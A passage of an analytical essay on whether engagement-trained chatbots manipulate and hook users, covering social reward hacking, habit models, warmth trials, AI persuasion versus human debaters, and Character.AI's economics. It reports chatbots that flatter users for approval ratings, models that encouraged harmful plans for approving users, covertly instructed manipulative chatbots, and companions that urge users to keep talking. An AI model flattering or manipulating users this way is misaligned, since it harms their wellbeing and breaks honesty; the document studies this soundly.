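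Most participants still found the manipulative chatbots helpful, including about 86 percent of those who talked with the second one about emotional problems. The trial is therefore good evidence that the manipulation was covert. It is weaker evidence of real harm, because the choices were hypothetical and people may follow advice more readily when nothing is at stake. It also does not test the argument's second premise, because the researchers gave the chatbots their hidden aim through instructions rather than by training them on engagement.

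### Four hard cases

A chatbot that secretly plans to harm its user for the sake of engagement has all four marks of manipulation and also counts as social reward hacking. The two concepts are more useful for judging chatbots that lack some of the marks.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm | Social reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher praises good work | Often | Yes | Little | No | No |
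| A slot machine displays its odds | Yes, for the owner | The designer's | Partial | Usually a loss | No, because it uses no social cues |
| A chatbot flatters because people rated flattery highly | Yes | Unclear | Usually | Sometimes | Yes, if it harms wellbeing |
| A user knowingly asks for flattery | Possibly | Unclear | Little at first | Depends on the person | Yes, if it raises the training signal and harms wellbeing |

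A teacher who praises a good essay, perhaps in carefully chosen words, hopes the student will write more like it. The student knows why teachers praise, learns something true about the essay and benefits from the encouragement. So planning to influence someone through reward isn't enough to make it wrongful manipulation. If the teacher instead praises every essay to get good scores on the end-of-year student survey, students can no longer learn from the praise which essays are good, and they don't know why they are receiving it. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings is in much the same position as this second teacher.

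Suppose a slot machine carries a notice that it pays back 90 cents per dollar on average. A person who plays 600 one-dollar spins an hour can then easily work out that they should expect to lose $60 an hour. But the notice doesn't cover how unpredictable wins keep people playing, so the machine's influence is still partly covert.

Even a notice that explained this would not help everyone, because a player who understood the machine perfectly might still fail to stop when they wanted to. This is the conflict between the impulsive and reflective selves in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, and it involves neither concealment nor coercion. A product can therefore exploit the way people respond to reward without manipulating them in the covert sense. For example, a chatbot company that published all its methods could still keep people talking longer than they wanted to.

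Of the four chatbots, the one that flatters because people rated flattery highly matters most to the argument, since it resembles what OpenAI released in April 2025. The incentive is clear, and users who take the praise for an honest opinion don't notice the influence. Intent is harder to establish. The models trained by Williams and colleagues encouraged harmful plans mainly when talking to users who would approve, which is too systematic to be chance. But the models could have learned to associate certain kinds of user with certain replies, which could produce that pattern without any planning.

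Carroll and colleagues discuss testing whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. To test flattery this way, an experimenter could tell a chatbot that a user distrusts compliments and see whether it finds another way to win approval. Changing its approach would suggest planning more strongly than continuing to compliment the user. Anyone who thinks manipulation requires intent would need such evidence before calling the flattery manipulative. The term "social reward hacking" applies with or without intent, provided the flattery does long-term harm.

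In the last case, a user writes "always take my side" in the chatbot's settings. Carroll and colleagues accept that people can meaningfully consent to influence, as when someone asks a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. By that standard, flattery on request is closer to persuasion than to manipulation. But consent covers only what a person could foresee. In a milder version of Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories, someone who wants cheering up after work may not expect to find a colleague's criticism harder to bear six months later. By then, they may like the flattery too much to change the setting.

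Knowing about flattery might not protect the user much. In the sycophancy experiments, attributing a reply to an AI didn't weaken its influence, but labelling a reply as AI-written doesn't warn the reader that it is flattering. A more direct test would warn half the participants that the model had instructions to agree with them. Kirk and colleagues' definition of social reward hacking has no exception for consent, so flattery the user requested could still count if it raised the training signal and harmed the user. People who think adults are entitled to choose things that are bad for them will find the definition too broad.

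### Warmth as something people choose

A defender of companion apps could object that this account treats kindness as a trick. People value warmth from friends, nurses and hairdressers, who also gain when someone comes back. One autistic man in Chen and Hiniker's study paid $40 for a companion that claimed to have had the same trouble with its family as he had. He said it helped his mental health and was worth the money. He knew he was talking to an AI, and an outsider who says the app exploited him needs some evidence that he is worse off.

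Experiments support part of this defence. De Freitas reviews studies in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. The main reason seems to be that people felt heard. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not accumulate, which gives people a reason to return every day, as it would with phone calls to a friend. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, but the two people had met briefly beforehand. The defence requires only that the companion does some good, even if other remedies do more.

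De Freitas would keep the features that support a secure attachment, including constant availability, empathy and validation, but remove guilt appeals and simulated distress when users say goodbye. Defenders of companion chatbots would lose little by accepting these removals, because people who value a warm companion have no obvious need for one that begs them to stay.

Validation is harder to classify because it can mean telling someone that their hurt makes sense or that they were right to shout at their sister. In the sycophancy experiments, endorsing what people had done made them less willing to apologise, but a warm tone had no such effect. A chatbot could therefore be kind about the hurt and still ask how the sister felt. A thumbs up doesn't record which kind of validation the user liked, so a company that trains on approval may reinforce both.

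## Whether the hold grows with use

The argument's third premise is that the hold on a person grows with use. The cause could be a change in the person, who might form a habit or come to want the chatbot more without enjoying it more. It could also be a change in the system, if the chatbot stores memories of the person or its developer retrains it on what users liked. Or it could be a change in the person's surroundings, if friendships and hobbies lapse while the person spends time chatting.

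Usage records alone don't show why someone uses a chatbot more. Suppose a person sends 10 messages a day in January and 30 a day in June. They may have formed a habit, the chatbot may have more information about them, or they may have grown less close to their friends. They may also have found that the chatbot is good at fixing spreadsheets, which is no cause for concern.

### A simple model of habit

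Suppose that a person's use of a chatbot in each period depends on a baseline and on a habit that past use has built up:

use = a + b × habit

Here a is how much the person would use the chatbot with no habit, and b is how much each unit of habit adds. After each period, the habit loses a share d of its size and gains that period's use:

new habit = (1 − d) × old habit + use

Let a = 1, b = 0.1 and d = 0.3. A newcomer has no habit, so use starts at 1. The habit is then 1, which raises use to 1.1 in the second period. The habit then loses 0.3 and gains 1.1, reaching 1.8, which raises use to 1.18. Each increase in use is four-fifths of the previous one, so use levels off at 1.5. This happens because a larger habit loses more each period. At a habit of 5, the loss is 1.5 per period, the same amount that use adds.

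If b is smaller than d, use settles at a × d / (d − b). Doubling b from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles that level from 1.5 to 3. If b is at least as large as d, the habit gains more than it loses in every period, so use keeps growing.

| Period | Use if b = 0.1 | Use if b = 0.2 | Use if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 1.69 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 2.23 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 2.73 | 6.7 |
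| 50 | 1.50 | 2.99 | 15.7 |
| Final level | 1.5 | 3 | None |

The delta rule has no equivalent of the last column, because a learned value can't rise above the reward itself. Real use can't grow forever either, because a job or the need for sleep would stop it. But the premise doesn't require endless growth, since a habit that triples someone's use and then levels off has still strengthened the product's hold on them. When b is close to d, a small difference in b makes a large difference to the final level, which might also explain why people differ so much. Raising b from 0.2 to 0.25 doubles the final level again, from 3 to 6.

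### Habit in social media use

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) estimated a model of this kind for social media. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. If social media use is partly habit, these people should have kept using it less after the payments stopped.

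The participants kept using the apps less after the payments ended, though the effect faded. While the payments lasted, they used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the comparison group, a reduction of 39 percent. The difference was 19 minutes a day over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day over the three weeks after that.

From these figures, Allcott and colleagues estimated that an extra minute of use per day for three weeks adds about 0.34 minutes per day over the next three weeks, and that habit loses about 70 percent of its strength every three weeks. In the model above, with three-week periods, b is therefore about 0.34 and d about 0.70. Since b is about half of d, use should settle at about twice what it would be without habit. In their own simulation, habit likewise accounts for about half of use, or 75 of the 153 minutes that participants spent on these apps each day.

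On these estimates, someone who began at the habit-free level of 78 minutes a day would reach about 105 minutes after three weeks and 133 after nine, then climb slowly toward 153. More than four-fifths of the increase would come in the first 12 weeks. The estimates come from people who already had established habits, so they may not hold for new users.

A habit can be harmless. Allcott and colleagues point out that it could come from learning to use a product better or from building a network of friends on it. They reserve the term "digital addiction" for habit combined with a self-control problem, in which people use something more than they would have chosen in advance. To measure self-control problems, they let a randomly chosen 60 percent of participants set their own daily limits for each app. Access to these limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks.

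In their model, habit roughly doubles the effect of poor self-control, because unplanned scrolling today makes scrolling more likely tomorrow. Removing self-control problems would cut use by 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent, compared with about 24 minutes if there were no habit.

People seem to know this and carry on anyway. Participants learned about the payments three weeks in advance, so they could have earned more by starting to break the habit early. They correctly predicted that cutting down would have lasting effects. Yet in the weeks before the payments, they cut their use by only about 12 percent as much as the model predicts for people who fully account for habit. Warning users that a chatbot is habit-forming might therefore change their beliefs more than their behaviour.

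One result fits the model badly. If limits weaken a habit, their effect should grow as the habit fades, but the effect shrank slightly over the experiment. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments.

Participants also varied widely around these averages. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. They note that the participants were volunteers, that the experiment began early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and that short videos have since become much more popular. Chatbots differ even more from the apps in the experiment, so the figures for b and d may not apply to them. Researchers could estimate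 b and d for chatbots by paying people to use one less for three weeks and recording what happens afterwards.

### Liking and wanting

The habit model tracks only how much people use something. If someone's use of a chatbot doubles, they may be enjoying it more. To distinguish enjoyment from dependence, in which people want something more than they like it or benefit from it, researchers need to measure liking and wanting separately.

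In their work on addiction, the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguished liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, as when someone enjoys a restaurant and books another table. But Robinson and Berridge proposed that repeated drug use can make the brain's wanting system more sensitive without making the drug more pleasant, so someone may crave a drug they no longer enjoy much.

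The more familiar pattern, in which both grow, also occurs with chatbots. In their paper on socioaffective alignment, Kirk and colleagues quote a blogger who became more attached to an AI character the longer they talked and came to enjoy its company more than that of 99 percent of people. The blogger also reported starting to feel addicted. Liking something a great deal therefore doesn't rule out a problem, and it makes the problem harder to identify because the person can truthfully say they keep coming back for the pleasure.

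Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether liking and wanting diverge when people talk repeatedly with relationship-seeking AI. Their paper, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, reports the most direct test of the third premise discussed here.

### A month with a warm or cold chatbot

Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth in small steps with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a language model's internal activity while it writes. They trained the vector to make Meta's Llama-3.1-70B claim feelings and experiences, joke with users, confide in them and show an interest in their lives. Adding the vector at full strength (+1) produced the warmest version, and subtracting it (−1) produced a cold, formal one. The trial used these two versions, two at half strength (+0.5 and −0.5) and the unaltered model.

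Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can persuade a chatbot to abandon them. In one test, simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation. Models relying on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

Making the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its score on standard tests of sycophancy rose from 37 to 89 percent as the strength increased from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Any effect of warmth in the trial may therefore be partly due to the model agreeing more with users.

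The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race, and randomly assigned each to one of the five versions. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and a follow-up survey about a month later.

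After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people rating the relationship-avoiding versions higher. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the two at any stage.

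Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. On average, it was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions. The rise was faster with the warmer ones, widening the gap between the warmest and coldest by about 1.2 points a week. Participants' sense that the chatbot understood them declined over the same period, and it declined faster with the warmer versions.

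The rise in separation distress came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. If attachment had been growing steadily, distress should have risen earlier too. Part of the rise may be ordinary sadness at finishing something enjoyable, since 93 percent of participants said they had enjoyed the study. Such sadness can't easily explain why distress rose more steeply with warmer versions of the chatbot, but that difference was only just statistically significant.

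Sadness at an ending is also an indirect measure of wanting, and the trial included two others. Participants who talked with relationship-seeking versions scored about 6 points higher on how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers before the trial. A month after a single session, the corresponding difference was about 1 point and not statistically significant.

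For the other measure, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44 percent did it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions didn't differ significantly on average, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, some perhaps just to be polite.

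### Who wanted it more and liked it less

Average liking could fall and average wanting could rise even if no participant experienced both changes. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated separate trends in liking and wanting for each participant. They measured liking by ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and wanting by separation distress.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
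| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The largest group both liked and wanted the chatbot more. The 23.0 percent who wanted it more while liking it less fit the pattern Robinson and Berridge described, and Kirk and colleagues treat this as a signal that dependence may be forming. It isn't a diagnosis, because the classification uses only the direction of each trend, so the group includes someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly. The jump in sadness in the final week would also have moved people into this group.

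Comparing the randomly assigned versions gives a better estimate of the effect of warmth. For every 23 people who talked with a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern, a difference of a little over 4 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 21 percent of people showed the pattern with the relationship-avoiding versions and 25 percent with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the people who showed the pattern would probably have done so with either version.

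The difference was larger between groups that differed in both the chatbot's warmth and the topic. There was one extra case for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one. The first group's conversations were closer to how people use a companion app.

Growing attachment would be less worrying if it came with some benefit. Couples often lose their early excitement but become closer and more supportive. The trial found no comparable benefit. Just after a conversation, relationship-seeking versions lifted people's mood by 2.5 points out of 100 more than relationship-avoiding ones did, but this difference shrank over the month. Warmth had no detectable effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, or on one of loneliness and social connection. The estimates were precise enough to rule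 out average effects larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction, so there was also no sign that a month of warmth harmed the average person.

People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. The emotional group was about the same as people who had only one session, while the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have replaced something more useful without doing direct harm. This explanation relies on comparing the month-long and single-session studies, whose participants came from the same pool but were not randomly assigned to one study or the other.

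### More warmth did not always mean more attachment

Liking, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked when the chatbot's warmth was at about half strength. If warmth worked like a drug whose hold grows with every increase in dose, attachment should have been highest at full strength. People reacted less well to the full-strength version, perhaps because a machine that claims a life story and strong feelings strikes them as false.

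So a company couldn't keep strengthening its hold on users just by making its chatbot warmer. But a company that tested several versions for engagement would end up with the moderate one, even without knowing this in advance. Warmth also appealed to people more in the first session than it did later, so a company that relied on ratings of single conversations, as approval training often does, would overestimate its appeal to someone who returns every day.

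A more basic limitation of the trial is that Kirk and colleagues set the schedule, so participants who grew more attached to the chatbot couldn't use it more. They also paid participants £12 an hour, so anyone who got bored and quit would lose money. They measured what people felt and intended, while Allcott's team measured how long people spent on their phones. A trial that also gave people free access after the paid month and counted their visits would show how those feelings and intentions relate to use.

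### Memory and retraining

A chatbot's hold can also grow because the system changes. In their earlier paper, Kirk and colleagues identify three features of close human relationships that memory could imitate. A chatbot that asks how last week's interview went gives the relationship continuity. If each side's messages shape the other's, the user may feel that the two depend on each other. After months of this, the chatbot may seem irreplaceable, because a rival would have to start from nothing. Kirk and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger if the same assistant carries out tasks such as managing the user's calendar.

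The trial offers a partial test, since half of the participants had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations. Participants rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without memory. But memory made no difference to how much they liked the chatbot, had no effect on most measures of attachment and did not improve wellbeing. It did make people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend and less of a tool, by 3 points.

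Warmth alone may have created the impression of a personal bond. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version still rated it 13 points more personalised than the others did. The chatbots with memory also had little to remember, at most a little over three hours of conversation. These results are evidence against the idea that memory quickly deepens attachment. They are weak evidence about whether a chatbot becomes irreplaceable, because participants had no rival chatbot to switch to and nothing to lose by switching.

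Unlike memory, retraining usually changes the chatbot for everyone. If a company trains its next model on the reactions of current users, their approval shapes the chatbot that later users get, including people who have never used the product. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, harmful behaviour grew more extreme over repeated rounds of such training, though the users were simulated. This growth occurs between releases, and a person who uses the product for years will find the chatbot gradually more attractive.

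Chatbots have become warmer. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score each reply from 1 to 10 on how relationship-seeking it was. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own model at a strength of +0.28, which is more than halfway from the unaltered version to the strength at which attachment peaked.

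Training on user approval could have produced this trend, but so could developers who wrote friendlier instructions or examples because they thought people would find a formal chatbot unpleasant. The scores also come from single replies to test prompts, many of which the researchers designed to bring out differences in warmth, so conversations about everyday tasks, such as working on a spreadsheet, may have changed less.

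### Other people and other activities

The hold may also grow because a person has lost touch with friends and has fewer other things to do. This can happen even if the chatbot doesn't become more rewarding and the person doesn't form a habit.

*Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of active users of companion apps, found that heavy users tended to have smaller social networks, but could not establish which came first. People might see less of their friends because they spend more time with a chatbot, or turn to a chatbot because they have few friends. The study found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Signs of problematic use were most common in two groups, lonely people with moderate use and people who seemed fulfilled but were dependent, so loneliness can't be the only reason people come to rely heavily on a chatbot.

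Random assignment could show which way the cause runs, but only if it varies how much people use a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the experience but let them choose how much to use it.

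In the revised report of October 2025, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on how people fared. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in. Because the trial randomised the conditions but not how much people used the chatbot, the link with heavy use is only a correlation. Someone going through a divorce might talk to a chatbot for hours and also feel lonelier by the end of the month, and the data would look the same as if the chatbot had made them lonelier.

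This doesn't show that heavy use is harmless either. If chatbots isolate some people, the effect should appear among the heaviest users, and a comparison between two kinds of chatbot would miss any harm that both cause equally. A trial that randomly encouraged some people to use a chatbot less, as Allcott's team did with social media, would test this better.

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* comes somewhat closer to varying the amount of use. Over five weeks, 60 people used the internet and AI as usual, while the researchers encouraged another 89 to use a commercial chatbot such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for social and emotional conversations. The researchers reported significant increases in perceived attachment, but described the study as exploratory. People who have agreed to seek emotional support from a chatbot for five weeks may also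 report attachment partly because they think the researchers expect it.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues detected no effect on loneliness, but ten minutes of conversation a day for five weeks could hardly have displaced anyone's social life. The effect of several hours a day over a year remains almost untested.

Small effects in the person, the system and the surroundings could matter more together than separately. In the habit model with a = 1 and d = 0.3, suppose that habit, the chatbot's memory and the loss of other company each contribute 0.1 to b, and that all three build up and fade at the same rate. Any one of them would raise use from 1 to 1.5. Any two would raise it to 3, and all three would bring b up to d, so use would keep growing until something outside the model stopped it.

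Fading enjoyment, by contrast, reduces use. If the novelty wears off and a falls from 1 to 0.6, habit alone raises use to only 0.9, less than on the first day. Someone could then use a chatbot less than when they started and still find it harder to give up.

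## What changes when the persuader has no human limits

The argument's fourth premise is that a machine lacks the limits that restrain human persuaders. A salesperson or a flattering friend has limited time and patience, gets tired, expects pay or favours, has their own needs, risks their reputation and can usually hold only one conversation at a time. A chatbot has none of these limits in the same form, though the company that runs it has some of them.

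### How a person's limits protect others

Some of these limits protect the other person in the conversation. After an hour of complaints about a colleague, a friend gets tired and changes the subject. By the third evening, the friend may say that the colleague has a point. If the complainer never asks about the friend's troubles, the friend may stop answering the phone. The complainer gets less sympathy but learns something about the quarrel and about how to treat friends.

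Yearsley, the former head of Cognea, made a similar comparison in MIT Technology Review. She wrote that casual friends may not reply after long neglect and a personal trainer won't turn up unpaid, but an artificial agent is always there. She also reported that people talked to automated assistants for longer than to human support staff doing the same job, though she gave no figures. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed returned to her companion app after several years away. The companion told her it had missed her and asked how she was, whereas a friend might first have asked where she had been.

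Human limits also have drawbacks, since a friend who is asleep at 3 a.m. can't offer comfort. And they don't always protect people. A salesperson on commission has a financial reason to keep talking, and a partner's needs can make it harder to leave the relationship.

Organisations got around individual fatigue long before chatbots. A casino can stay open all night by staffing its tables in shifts. It still has to pay for those shifts, so for a company, fatigue is mostly an expense.

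### People, media and chatbots compared

| | Broadcast television | Recommender feed | Human persuader | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more hour with one person | Almost nothing for another viewer, but a lot for a new programme | Very little | An hour's pay | Computing, perhaps a few cents |
| Adaptation to the individual | None | Selects items for each person | Chooses words for each person | Writes words for each person |
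| Speed of feedback | Hours or days, from audience figures | Seconds, from clicks and viewing time | Immediate | Immediate within a chat, slower through retraining |
| Supply of new content | A fixed schedule | Whatever creators upload | Until the person tires | Endless, though it may become repetitive |
| Ability to answer back | No | No, though other users can | Yes | Yes |

A chatbot's main advantage over a feed is that it can reply, since feeds are already cheap to run, available all night and quick to adjust. When someone doubts a compliment, a chatbot can explain why they deserved it, while a feed can only show them another video. A human flatterer can also explain, but only to a few people, whereas a chatbot can do it for many at a cost closer to that of a feed.

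### What an hour of conversation costs

The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a popular companion app, lets us estimate the cost of an hour of chatbot conversation. The company spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August 2026, according to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*, which cites Reuters. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), citing a court filing by a group of US states, reports that the app had about 12 million monthly users who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it.

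If all 12 million monthly users opened the app every day, they spent 24 million hours a day on it, or about 5.8 billion hours over the eight months. The computing bill then works out to just under 1 cent an hour. The true figure is probably higher, because many monthly users don't open an app every day. If only a quarter did on a typical day, the cost was about 4 cents an hour. The cost could also be lower, if part of the bill paid for training models instead of running them.

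In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid professional canvassers £140 an hour to hold text conversations, and ordinary online workers £12. Since a pound is worth more than a dollar, the canvasser's hourly pay would buy at least 14,000 hours of chatbot conversation at 1 cent an hour, or 3,500 at 4 cents. The online worker's would buy at least 1,200 or 300. The £140 rate was for a research study, and ordinary canvassing may pay less. Character.AI's models may also be cheaper to run than the ones the study used. But even if the chatbot cost $1 an hour, the canvasser's hourly pay would buy more than 140 hours.

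To provide 24 million hours of individual conversation a day with human staff, a company would need 3 million people working eight-hour shifts. Even if only a quarter of Character.AI's users were active each day, the company would need 750,000 people.

These sums leave out the cost of attracting users, which can be high even when conversation is cheap. Candy.AI, which sells an AI girlfriend app, spends more than 65 percent of its revenue on winning new customers, according to company documents described in HeadTopics' *Candy.AI Reports $221M Annual Revenue as Leading AI Adult Platform*. At its reported revenue, that is more than $140 million a year.

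### AI against debaters and canvassers

The low cost of AI conversation matters more if AI models are also persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The discussions typically lasted about 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

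The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice, were paid for research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

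| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The fourth experiment measured donations. It compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and both asked for donations to that charity. Afterwards, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, those who talked with canvassers gave an average of 6.6 pence more, and those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to,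 which is more relevant to reward than the donations are.

The AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

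Stamina doesn't explain the result, since Hackenburg and colleagues found no decline in the human persuaders' effectiveness even though they often held several conversations in a row. Sessions took place in four-hour windows, so the study didn't test how people would cope with months of persuading full-time. The study also put the humans at a slight disadvantage, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

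An AI that persuades people by packing in more facts may not have the same advantage when it praises them, since a friend can say "that's brilliant" as convincingly in two words as a machine can in 300. Fast replies could still increase how often a person is rewarded. Suppose someone takes 30 seconds to read each reply and write the next message. A human who needs 95 seconds to respond could send about 29 replies an hour, while a chatbot that responds instantly could send 120. If each reply contained a compliment, the chatbot would deliver about four times as many. However, a friend on the phone also responds at once, and someone who hears 120 compliments an hour may soon stop caring about them.

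Changing a belief in one conversation is different from reinforcing a habit. Someone might change their mind about a tax after talking to a chatbot and never open it again, or talk to one every night without changing any opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade people of something specific and measured opinions and donations. They did not train it for engagement or measure whether anyone wanted to come back.

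The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect among respondents from those experiments had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A persuader who wanted a lasting effect might therefore have to keep talking to the same people. Low costs would make that affordable, but the researchers did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

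### The limits that remain

A chatbot can talk indefinitely, but its users need to sleep, work and eat. Character.AI's reported average of two hours a day is already an eighth of a 16-hour waking day, and any further hour has to come from work, other people or other entertainment. Unlimited availability matters mainly when the user wants to go on and a human would have stopped, such as late at night or when the user is telling the same story for the fifth time. One user in Chen and Hiniker's study told his companion that its words had made him feel better, which could have been a natural place to stop. The companion asked for more detail and added, "I've got all the time for you."

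Boredom also limits use. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the warmer chatbots less engaging as the weeks passed. A company can respond with new characters, voices or pictures, but these cost money to develop, and a rival may offer them first.

Competition weakens any one company's hold on a user without necessarily reducing how much that person uses companion apps. One participant in Chen and Hiniker's study preferred Nomi to Replika because its pictures looked more lifelike. He was then drawn to Kindroid because it allowed explicit images, and to another app because its images could be even more explicit. He could easily leave any of these apps, but the companies were competing to give him more of what kept him using them. General-purpose assistants compete for the same people. CzechCrunch's *Svěřují mu svá největší tajemství* suggests that assistants that also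 carry out tasks may threaten Tolan, a companion app with a cartoon alien, more than other companions do.

Persuaders must also reach people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms may block AI accounts, and that few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with a stranger. These are serious obstacles for political campaigns, but much smaller ones for a companion app, whose users open it because they want to talk.

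A human flatterer who is caught may lose friends, and a company's reputation can suffer too. But outsiders are less likely to notice how a chatbot behaves in private chats, so the consequences may come late. Character.AI faced investigations and lawsuits over alleged harm to children before it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court document in which the company gave possible legal liabilities, dealings with regulators and high costs as reasons it could not support its business.

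### When another message loses money

Whether a company wants its users to talk for longer depends partly on how it charges them. Its monthly profit from one user, before salaries and other overheads, is roughly:

profit = subscription fee + hours of use × (other income per hour − computing cost per hour)

Suppose a subscription is a flat $10 a month and each hour of chat costs the company 10 cents in computing. With no other income, the company makes about $7 a month from someone who chats for an hour a day and loses about $2 on someone who chats for four. If advertisements or paid messages bring in another 15 cents an hour, it makes about $11.50 from the first person and $16 from the second, so the heavier user becomes the more profitable one.

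A flat subscription still gives a company an incentive to encourage use, because people who never open an app will probably cancel. In the example, increasing someone's use from one hour a day to two costs the company another $3 a month, which is worth paying only if the extra hour raises the chance that they stay subscribed by enough to cover it. A company that relies on flat fees therefore has reason to want people to return but little reason to want long conversations, so it might train for return visits and still try to keep replies short.

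Usage caps limit how much heavy users cost the company. They can also give people a stopping point that the chatbot doesn't provide, but only if the cap ends the conversation. If users can pay to continue, the cap lets the company charge them when they most want another reply.

Character.AI shows that heavy use can be a problem for a company even when each hour of use costs it little. Its computing cost an average of $7 million a month, but its monthly revenue, including subscriptions and advertising, peaked at $5.3 million in August. Even that peak covered only about 76% of the average computing bill, before paying staff. Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment*, citing court documents and reporting by 404 Media, describes how the company tried to fix this by introducing advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, and by using simpler models for some conversations. Users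 noticed more advertisements and usage limits.

People were willing to talk to Character.ai's characters for hours, but that did not save the company. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company considered its business unsustainable even without its legal costs. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, but in December 2026 it agreed to sell the app and business for $24.7 million in cash, subject to a judge's approval, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*.

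### How ChatGPT and companion apps earn money

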